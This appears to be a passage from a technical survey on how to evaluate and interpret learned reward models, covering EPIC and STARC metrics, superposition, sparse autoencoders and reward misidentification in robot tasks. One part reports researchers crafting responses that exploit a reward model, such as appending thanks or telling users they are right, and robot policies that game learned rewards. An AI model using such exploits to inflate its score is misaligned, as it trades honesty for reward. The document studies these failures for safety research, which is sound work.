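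The most direct way to measure regret is to train a policy on each reward model and evaluate the policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this takes a lot of compute, and that it is hard to tell whether a bad policy comes from a bad reward or from a failure of policy training. A good result can also mislead. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that is highest for A, then C, then B. Policies trained on the user's true reward and on the learned reward both go to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy trained on the learned reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

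### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance between reward functions called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It is unaffected by changes to a reward function that cannot alter the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another such change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any bounded function of the state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If Φ measures closeness to a goal, a robot gains points for approaching the goal and loses them for backing away. Over a long route these terms cancel, except for one that depends only on where the robot started.

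EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, and E averages over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn at random. Potential shaping cancels out of this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

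A developer would score a feature this way by measuring the distance between the reward with the feature and the reward without it. Gleave and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in simulated control tasks, with and without a penalty for large control inputs. When the evaluator rates a complete answer or route as a single choice, the distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards. The distance between a reward for correctness and a reward for citations is 0 on the training data described earlier and 0.71 on answers where the two features vary independently.

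The coverage distribution therefore matters as much as the reward. The table below uses the coffee robot's weights of 4 for uprightness, 2 for distance to the laptop and 1 for distance to the person. Each distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the features vary independently. Uprightness has a standard deviation of 0.02 on careful routes and 0.3 when some of the cups tip over.

| Feature removed | EPIC distance, careful routes | EPIC distance, some cups tip over |
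|---|---|---|
| Uprightness of cup | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Distance to person | 0.23 | 0.11 |

On routes where the robot carries the cup carefully, the cup's uprightness hardly varies, so it looks like the least important feature. If a developer dropped it for that reason, the reward would not depend on whether the robot kept the cup upright.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large if an optimised policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose even with good coverage, since 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600 when γ is 0.99.

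They also built a reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. In a simulated maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward model trained on preference comparisons. The last column gives the true reward earned by a policy trained on each. A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2.

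| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture of both | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On data from either policy alone, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the learned model did, but training on Mirage led to a far worse policy. Data from a mixture of the two policies revealed the problem because the mixture got around the wall as the expert did and then wandered off the direct path.

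EPIC's standard form gets broad coverage by pairing states at random, including pairs that no real movement could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

Skalse and colleagues developed STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, which takes account of how the environment works. A STARC metric standardises each reward, divides it by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. One way to standardise uses the value V(s) of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random:

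c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

This time S′ is drawn from the states that action a can lead to. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee, because its bound is relative to the size of the reward function, which can be very large even if all policies earn nearly the same amount.

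The two methods give different results for the evaluator's sunny-day bonus in the weather example. Removing the bonus does not change how policies rank, so the STARC distance is zero. The EPIC distance is positive because EPIC's standard form does not take into account that the robot cannot change the weather. STARC is better for deciding whether a feature matters in one known environment, but EPIC is safer if the environment may change.

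Skalse and colleagues compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC metric. Estimates are much less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated STARC distance of 0.90 instead of 0, while a reward and its negative had a distance of 1.71. The method still ranked the five rewards in the expected order, but a developer could not have told from an estimate of 0.90 whether removing a feature was harmless.

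Both methods also need a reference reward to compare the reduced reward with. The evaluator's true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, so a developer would usually have to use the full reward model. A feature missing from both the full and reduced models cannot affect the distance between them. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a model's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in, but establishing ε still takes evidence from the evaluator.

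### Choosing a test

In the citation example, each test measures something different:

| Test | Correctness | Citations | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the feature and ask the evaluator | Picked 88% of the time | Picked 50% of the time | Whether the evaluator cares |
| Change the feature and score both versions | +1 point | +1 point | Whether this model's score depends on it |
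| Remove the feature, refit and check accuracy | No loss | No loss | Whether other features can replace it on these data |
| Remove the feature, refit and optimise a policy | Regret of 2 | No regret | What its absence costs when the policy has other options |

A developer who wants to know which features a reward model must represent should start with what the evaluator cares about, because an ablation test can only remove features that someone has already included. Accuracy after refitting is more useful for checking the data. If the model is just as accurate after refitting without a feature the evaluator cares about, the comparisons do not separate that feature from another one, and the developer needs new pairs in which the two differ.

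## Why is it hard to find the features inside a learned reward model?

When a reward model is a neural network, a developer could look in its internal numbers for features that nobody thought to list or ablate. But there are many ways to divide the same numbers into features, and neither the data nor the scores show which division is right.

### Different features can produce the same data

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a general version of this problem exists in unsupervised learning, where a system receives examples without labels. The proof assumes that a few independent factors generate each example, as an object's shape, size and position generate a picture of it. If there are two or more factors and their distributions are continuous, infinitely many other sets of independent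 factors, in which every factor mixes all the original ones, would generate exactly the same examples. A method that receives only the examples therefore cannot tell which set generated them.

The simplest case has two independent features with normal distributions. Let c be the correctness of an answer and l its length, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define two mixtures:

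u = (c + l)/√2 and v = (c − l)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A round cloud of points looks the same after a rotation, so u and v are also independent and normal. Since c and l can be calculated from u and v, any process that generates answers from c and l has an equivalent that starts from u and v. The two processes produce the same answers, but raising u alone makes an answer both more correct and longer.

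If the features had uniform distributions, the cloud would be a square, and turning it would give a different shape. The proof handles such cases in four steps:

1. Replace each feature's value with its percentile.
2. Convert the percentiles into values from a normal distribution.
3. Rotate, so that every new feature depends on every old one.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

An answer at the 90th percentile for correctness and the 50th for length is at the 82nd percentile on both mixed features. Lowering only its correctness to the median moves it to the median on both mixed features.

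Knowing a model's reward is not enough to identify the features it uses. Suppose the reward is 2c, where c is a feature other than length. If ℓ is length, the same reward can be written as √2u + √2v, where u = (c + ℓ)/√2 and v = (c − ℓ)/√2. A model that ignores length can therefore be described just as accurately as rewarding two features that both involve length.

Despite the theorem, a method may still find the features if it adds assumptions about what they are like. But Locatello and colleagues found the common assumptions unreliable. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors were known, using six methods designed to separate factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Including the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also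 found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

Researchers who study language models now often assume instead that each feature is absent from most inputs. Most points then lie along the true axes, and rotated axes fit them badly. The theorem does not cover features that are exactly zero much of the time, because they have no probability density. The assumption also explains how a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

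### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. One of its networks had to store five features in two dimensions. The paper calls this arrangement superposition. A reward model whose last layer has 4,096 dimensions may therefore represent more than 4,096 features there.

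Suppose a network uses two internal numbers to store three features of an answer: whether it contains an invented quotation, whether it contains a recipe, and whether it is in French. The network gives these features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and adds up the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two numbers by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets any negative result to zero.

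| Features present | Internal numbers | Reading for quotation | Reading for recipe | Reading for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation and recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when an answer has one feature, too low when it has two, and useless when it has three. If each of the three features independently occurs in 5% of answers, only 0.7% of answers have two or more, so errors are rare. If each occurs in 50% of answers, half of the answers have two or more.

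Superposition can also give a reward model spurious features. Its score is a weighted sum of the internal numbers, and the three directions above add up to zero, so the effects of the three features on the score must also add up to zero. The model therefore cannot deduct two points for an invented quotation without changing the score for at least one of the other features. With weights of −2 and 0, it also adds one point for a recipe and one for French. These side effects are much smaller in a large model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a two-point penalty would change another feature's effect by about 0.03 points, although many small changes can add up.

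According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Harmful answers can be both rare and safety-critical, and a training penalty averaged over ordinary comparisons does not guarantee them a clean direction.

As a result, people inspecting a network often find that a single neuron (one of the network's internal numbers) responds to several unrelated things. In the example, the first number responds to all three features. But a mixed neuron does not prove that the network ran out of room. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which mixed neurons arose from noise or from a sparsity penalty in training.

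### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a separate network that takes the internal numbers x of the model under study, converts them into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is called a latent, and each latent has a direction, which is its column of W₂. The rebuilt x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active latents plus a constant. Training minimises

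‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second term penalises a lot of activity in f, for example by adding up its entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions instead keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

The penalty selects one description among many. In the example with three features, the numbers (1, 0) could mean one unit of "quotation", or 1.5 units of "quotation" plus half a unit each of "recipe" and "French". Both rebuild (1, 0) exactly, but the entries add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty.

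Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers look at the texts on which a latent is most active, or ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. In a reward model, they can also calculate the latent's effect on the score, using a formula Nadaf gives. If w is the list of weights that turns the last layer into a score, and d is the latent's direction, then each unit of the latent's activity adds w·d to the score. This would give a developer a list of features with their effects, as long as the latents really are the model's features.

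### Whether the latents are the model's features

There are good reasons to doubt that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a unique and complete list of features that do not divide any further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, mainly using eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

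To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 between the two largest autoencoders, so there is no sign that the list of latents becomes complete at some size.

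Larger autoencoders also merge features that smaller ones keep apart. In an example from Leask and colleagues, an autoencoder needs six latents to represent three colours and three shapes separately, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own, so a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2 with separate latents and √2 (about 1.41) with a combined one. Both versions reconstruct the input equally well, so training favours the combined latent even though colour and shape vary independently.

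To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts, it picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the evidence that many latents are partly composite is stronger than the evidence that they are entirely composite.

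*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a failure that is more worrying for safety, in which the latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose one feature is "harmful advice" and another is "instructions for making poison", which is always harmful. An autoencoder can add the "harmful advice" direction to the poison latent and leave the "harmful advice" latent inactive on poison instructions. The paper proves that this lowers the sparsity penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect, so training encourages it whenever the narrower feature sometimes occurs. A developer who checks that the "harmful advice" latent lowers the score would then wrongly assume that the check covers poison.

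Some features may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues mention evidence that a cluster of GPT-2 latents represents the days of the week as a cycle, which takes at least two dimensions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that treating features as directions is at best a useful approximation.

The usual defence of sparse autoencoders is that a description can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues accept this, and recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is a fair reply if the task is to find some way of changing a model's behaviour, but a weaker one if the task is to list which features a reward model rewards or penalises. If a larger autoencoder splits "rude" into ten latents that are never active together, each contributes a tenth as much to the average score,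 and rudeness drops down a ranking of features even though the reward model has not changed.

Two papers from 2026 still raise doubts about sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained autoencoders with random baselines, and cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports hidden redundancy among latents, and finds that some latents mix several meanings.

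### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

In an informal 2024 experiment, researchers trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on each of six layers of an open reward model with roughly seven billion parameters. They took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps from a public Anthropic dataset, used a quick approximation to shortlist 300 latents, and then switched those off one at a time. One latent responded to the words "I don't know", and switching it off raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers then used these findings to write responses that exploited the model. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling users that they were right and the chatbot was wrong.

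Switching off the responsible latents usually closed only part of the gap between the original and the altered responses. Other latents, or information that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, must account for the rest. For example, the model's penalty for web addresses was spread across separate latents for different parts of an address.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided unexplained remainders by making the latents part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, works as follows:

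1. Take the internal numbers halfway through a Llama 3 language model at the last token of each sentence, for 50 million text sequences, and train a sparse autoencoder on them.
2. Discard the second half of the language model and connect the autoencoder's first stage to the first half.
3. Give each latent a weight, and let the score be the sum of each latent's activity multiplied by its weight.
4. Train the weights and the first half of the language model on about 80,000 preference comparisons, keeping the autoencoder fixed.

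The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 latents, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The score is the weighted sum of the latents, so each latent's contribution to the sum is exactly its effect on the score.

This transparency did not obviously make the scores worse. SARM got 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model nearly twice its size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Its score fell to 68.4 when random starting values replaced the trained autoencoder, so the pretraining helps. However, a latent can help prediction without having a clear meaning.

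The latents may not mean what their labels suggest. GPT-4o wrote each label from examples of text that activated the latent. One latent with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but the first of its published examples is a stock closing that invites the user to ask more questions. If the latent responds partly to polite endings, its label names a desirable feature and leaves out a spurious one. The last training step also has no reconstruction term, so nothing in that step keeps a latent's meaning from changing.

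Zhang and colleagues also tried to control the model by changing the weight of one latent related to safety. Scores for good responses to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. But they chose the latent because it was more active in preferred safety responses than in rejected ones, and a latent for the wording of refusals could show the same difference. Adding a refusal phrase to a dangerous answer would help distinguish the two kinds of latent.

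### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can recover a feature that has no effect on the score, as with the coffee robot's apple. In the last layer, the score changes only when the activations move along one direction, given by the weights w. If the layer has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 dimensions at right angles to w, and a probe can read a feature stored entirely within them even though it doesn't affect the score.

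Comparing the probe's own weights with w is not a safe shortcut. Suppose correctness c moves two internal numbers along (1, 0) and length l moves them along (0.6, 0.8). The internal numbers are then

h = (c + 0.6l, 0.8l)

A probe with weights (0, 1.25) recovers length exactly. A reward model with weights (2, −1.5) gives a score of 2c, where c is correctness, and ignores length. Pushing h one step along the probe's weights raises length by 1.56 but also lowers correctness by 0.94, so the score falls by 1.875. That drop could be mistaken for a penalty on length. Correctness changes along with length because the direction that best reads a feature differs from the direction in which h moves when that feature changes.

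The effect of a feature in an earlier layer on the score depends on everything computed afterwards, so knowing the feature's true direction is not enough to work out that effect. The developer has to change the layer's activations and run the rest of the network to see how the score changes.

Nadaf tested six concepts in a Skywork reward model by estimating a direction for each one from contrasting texts, adding it to the model's activations and recording the score. All six directions raised the score. They included both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, so the directions probably shared something else that the model rewards. In every case, the effect was also about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. This would be expected if the directions were added near the output, and it means that the intervention provided little information beyond the cosine.

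### Contribution and cause

Researchers can look for the parts of the network that produce the score instead of looking for features. Nadaf compared components' contributions with the effects of swapping them in two models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, with two components per layer: an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes it at each word. A component's contribution, or attribution, is what it adds to the last layer, multiplied by w. The swap, called activation patching, replaces the component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one, then lets the later layers run.

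For one pair about helpfulness, the three largest contributions in Skywork came from the last three feed-forward blocks, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. The three largest patching effects were in the first two layers, at 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the patching effects across all 64 components.

| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
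|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

The two helpfulness correlations and Skywork's correctness correlation are statistically significant. But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the average for each model is based on only three pairs, while Nadaf used about 695 for the attributions.

According to Nadaf, parallel paths compensate when a late block fails, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to an early one. That seems right, but it also limits what patching can show. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward block moved the score by 30 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in helpfulness pairs was 6.4. Such a large change suggests that the replacement put the network into a state that no real response produces. The network needs the first block to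 work at all, but that doesn't mean the block represents helpfulness. Nadaf's reward-lens software includes a check for such unnatural states, and patching results are much more convincing after this kind of check.

### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used internal ablation to study helpfulness and harmlessness, two features that often conflict. They trained reward models from six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, using helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 54 reward models. The conflict showed in how the models chose between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it. The harmlessness models preferred the refusal 96% of the time, the helpfulness models 0.2%, and the mixed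 models 42%.

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons responsible by selecting the 10% with the highest average activity on the relevant data and setting them to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and often interferes with the other.

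Their results for individual tasks suggest a simpler explanation:

| Reward model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Prefer refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 71.9% |
| Harmlessness | Prefer answering safe requests that look unsafe | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | Prefer refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| Helpfulness | Prefer answering safe requests that look unsafe | 91.4% | 70.1% |

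Every figure moved toward 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The same happened on almost all the tasks with two responses to choose from. Any damage that makes scores noisier would have this effect, and would raise accuracy wherever the model had usually been wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova also observed that the scores shrank toward zero after ablation, which fits this explanation. Choosing neurons by their average activity may well select those that are active on any text. A comparison with equally active neurons from outside the chosen sets would help test this, though the method makes such neurons hard to find.

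Of all the neurons in either set, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons in only one set never lowered them by more than 1.2. A 50% overlap means that the shared group was about twice as large as either of the others, but that is not enough to explain why the drops were so much larger.

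Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored a task +1 if both copies moved performance in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50 and randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.38. This is better evidence than the ablations that the objectives compete for the same neurons, because noise from the copying should affect both groups. But on helpfulness tasks the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to show much. Competition for neurons also doesn't show that the model confuses the two features, since superposition lets two features share neurons and still have separate directions.

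### Whether behavioural tests make this unnecessary

A developer could skip looking for features inside the model and only test how editing a response changes its score. The evaluator needs the scores to be right, whatever happens inside the network, and every claim about a latent eventually needs a behavioural test anyway. For example, the labels in SARM are guesses until someone edits a response and checks the score.

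Simple methods can also find much of what decomposition finds. In the Anthropic dataset behind the 2024 experiment, 940 comparisons have a web address only in the rejected response, and 199 have one only in the preferred response. A text search is enough to predict that a model trained on these data will penalize web addresses. The automated search that discovered one reward model's preference for triple spaces used only the model's scores.

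Looking inside a reward model can reveal features that behavioural tests miss. Those tests cover only features that someone thought to vary or that a search turned up, and a search rarely turns up a feature that hardly varies among its sampled responses. An autoencoder can have a latent for a feature that appears in none of those responses, as long as the feature appeared in the autoencoder's training text.

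Decomposition could also help find missing features, which are hard to find with searches based on scores. In a model like SARM, a latent with a weight near zero represents something that the network distinguishes but that barely affects the score. An evaluator who looked at examples of these latents might notice features that should affect it. None of the four reward-model studies tried this, and the evaluator would need a good way to narrow down the 65,536 latents.

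It is therefore more sensible to use decomposition to suggest features and behavioural tests to decide whether the score depends on them. Failing to find a feature through decomposition is weak evidence that it is absent, because the autoencoder may have too few latents or may absorb a general feature into narrower ones. No autoencoder can reveal a feature that the network does not compute, so adding latents will not help if the reward model has no information about whether a cited source exists.

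## Can preference comparisons alone identify the features that matter?

In the citation example, every correct answer in the training data has citations and no incorrect answer does, so the two features always differ by the same amount, d, within a pair. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, the difference between the scores is

w₁d + w₂d = (w₁ + w₂)d

The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) predict every choice equally well, and any number of further comparisons of the same kind would not favour either. The two sets disagree when one answer scores higher on one feature and lower on the other. Given a correct answer without citations and an incorrect answer with them, the first set gives a probability of 0.73 that the evaluator picks the correct answer, and the second gives 0.35. If (1, 0) is right, ten comparisons like this one will typically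 favour it by about 19 to 1.

Preference comparisons provide information about a feature's weight only if the feature differs between the two answers in some pair. For example, a dataset may contain many correct answers without citations and many incorrect answers with them. If each is paired only with an answer of its own kind, any weights for correctness and citations would fit the comparisons equally well.

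Real features rarely coincide exactly. If the differences in two features have a correlation of 0.95, a developer can recover both weights but needs roughly ten times as many comparisons as if the features varied independently. At 0.99, it takes about fifty times as many. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the set that training produces depends on factors such as the starting values and the penalty on large weights.

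### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity would remain with infinite data. They group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the group gives the same result for that purpose. Their setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and they prove the following about comparisons:

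| Comparisons | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between all possible fragments of behaviour | Only the rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Rewards of transitions the system can never reach, and some potential shaping |
| Error-free choices between all possible fragments | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero |

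An evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. How often the fallible evaluator picks A over B shows the size of the gap between the two rewards, while an evaluator who always picks the better option reveals only the order. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can either secure outcome B or take a gamble with equal chances of A and C, and the evaluator ranks A above B above C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit that ranking and favour B, but rewards of 3, 1 and 0 also fit it and favour the gamble.

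With that exception, Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data does not matter if the developer only wants the best policy in the same environment, but it can matter a lot in a different one. For example, if cups could not fall off the table in the environment used for the comparisons, the comparisons give no information about the reward for a falling cup.

This result is more optimistic than the citation example because the theorems assume comparisons of every possible behaviour, including those where one feature changes without the other. They also assume that the evaluator chooses exactly according to the formula. If two features always vary together in an environment, a robot there doesn't need to know their individual weights. The danger comes from features that vary together in the comparisons but that the policy can change separately.

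### A robot that did not learn to scratch

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulated robot tasks. Causal confusion means attributing the evaluator's choices to features that merely correlate with the ones that caused them. To produce training behaviour, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They paired each of 324 such runs with every other and labelled the 52,326 pairs using the task's true reward. They then trained a neural network reward model on these labels and optimised a policy against it.

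| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Policy training did not cause the failures, because in every task the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful policy did. For itch scratching, the average scores were 16.6 and 10.3, respectively.

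For example, in most of the feeding robot's training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving backward along one axis nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward the signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs could not fix this error, because position relative to the mouth did matter.

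Scratching is a more complicated feature. The tool has to touch the target, the point of contact has to move by more than a minimum distance from the previous one, and the force must stay below a limit. The reward model had all the necessary measurements, including the tool's position and force at the previous step. Even so, more data barely helped:

| Comparisons | Accuracy on new pairs | Success at scratching |
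|---|---|---|
| 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% |

Tien and colleagues also tried using larger networks, using error-free preferences, and removing the inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as the robot's joint angles. None of these changes produced a policy that scratched successfully. Performance improved greatly only when they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

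They suspect that the network tends to learn simple correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a run. The true rule involves many variables, each of which matters only in some situations. As evidence, they found that the learned reward's sensitivity to each input stayed roughly constant over a run, although the force on the tool, for example, should matter mainly during contact. The way they made the training runs may have contributed to this, because a run with fewer random actions is probably better in almost every respect.

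Strict ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. The true reward generated the labels without errors, so it would have predicted essentially all of them, while the learned reward predicted only 95.4% of its own training comparisons. The true reward therefore fit the data better, but training failed to find it. Identifiability concerns what an ideal learner could infer from the data, and a real network may infer less.

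Simpler rewards can be easier to learn. In a fourth task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the true reward depended essentially on one input, forward speed. A reward learned from 52,326 comparisons correctly scored the expert policy above the policy trained on that learned reward. But Tien and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy would be. Some models that correctly predicted 99.5% of held-out preferences led to worse policies than others that predicted 98.5%.

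### What the evaluator is assumed to be judging

To infer a reward from choices, a developer has to assume how the evaluator makes them. When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the regret of a clip, which in an environment without chance events is

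regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

Here V* is the total reward the best policy would earn from a given state onward. The probability of choosing a clip is a logistic function of the difference in regret.

Suppose a robot five steps from its goal loses one point per step. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people pick each clip equally often. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people pick the first clip 98% of the time.

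If people do choose this way and the developer assumes summed rewards, the reward model has to produce a gap of 4 points between the clips. It can do this by assigning a reward of 0 to each step toward the goal and −2 to each step away. This adds a feature, progress toward the goal, that the evaluator does not value for its own sake. Here the addition is potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same, but a developer who reads the weights would misunderstand what the evaluator wants.

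A worse ambiguity arises if people compare clips by adding up the rewards. When both clips last two steps, adding 2 points to every step raises both totals by 4. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1 per step. The first makes the robot hurry to its goal, and the second makes it stay away from the goal as long as possible. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem because their comparisons include fragments of different lengths.

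Knox and colleagues prove that infinite comparisons based on regret always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They also prove that comparisons based on summed rewards may not do so if:

- people make no errors
- trajectories from the same state can have different lengths
- each clip contains only one step

In a grid-world experiment with real people, the regret model predicted choices better and led to better policies. However, it assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in domains they don't know well.

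Another option is to change how people answer so that their choices match the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in a game where a vehicle makes deliveries. They first taught everyone the game's scoring rules so they could check each person's choices against a known reward. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret brought their choices closer to the corresponding model. Training people to calculate one or the other also brought their choices closer, and a developer could do this without knowing the true reward.

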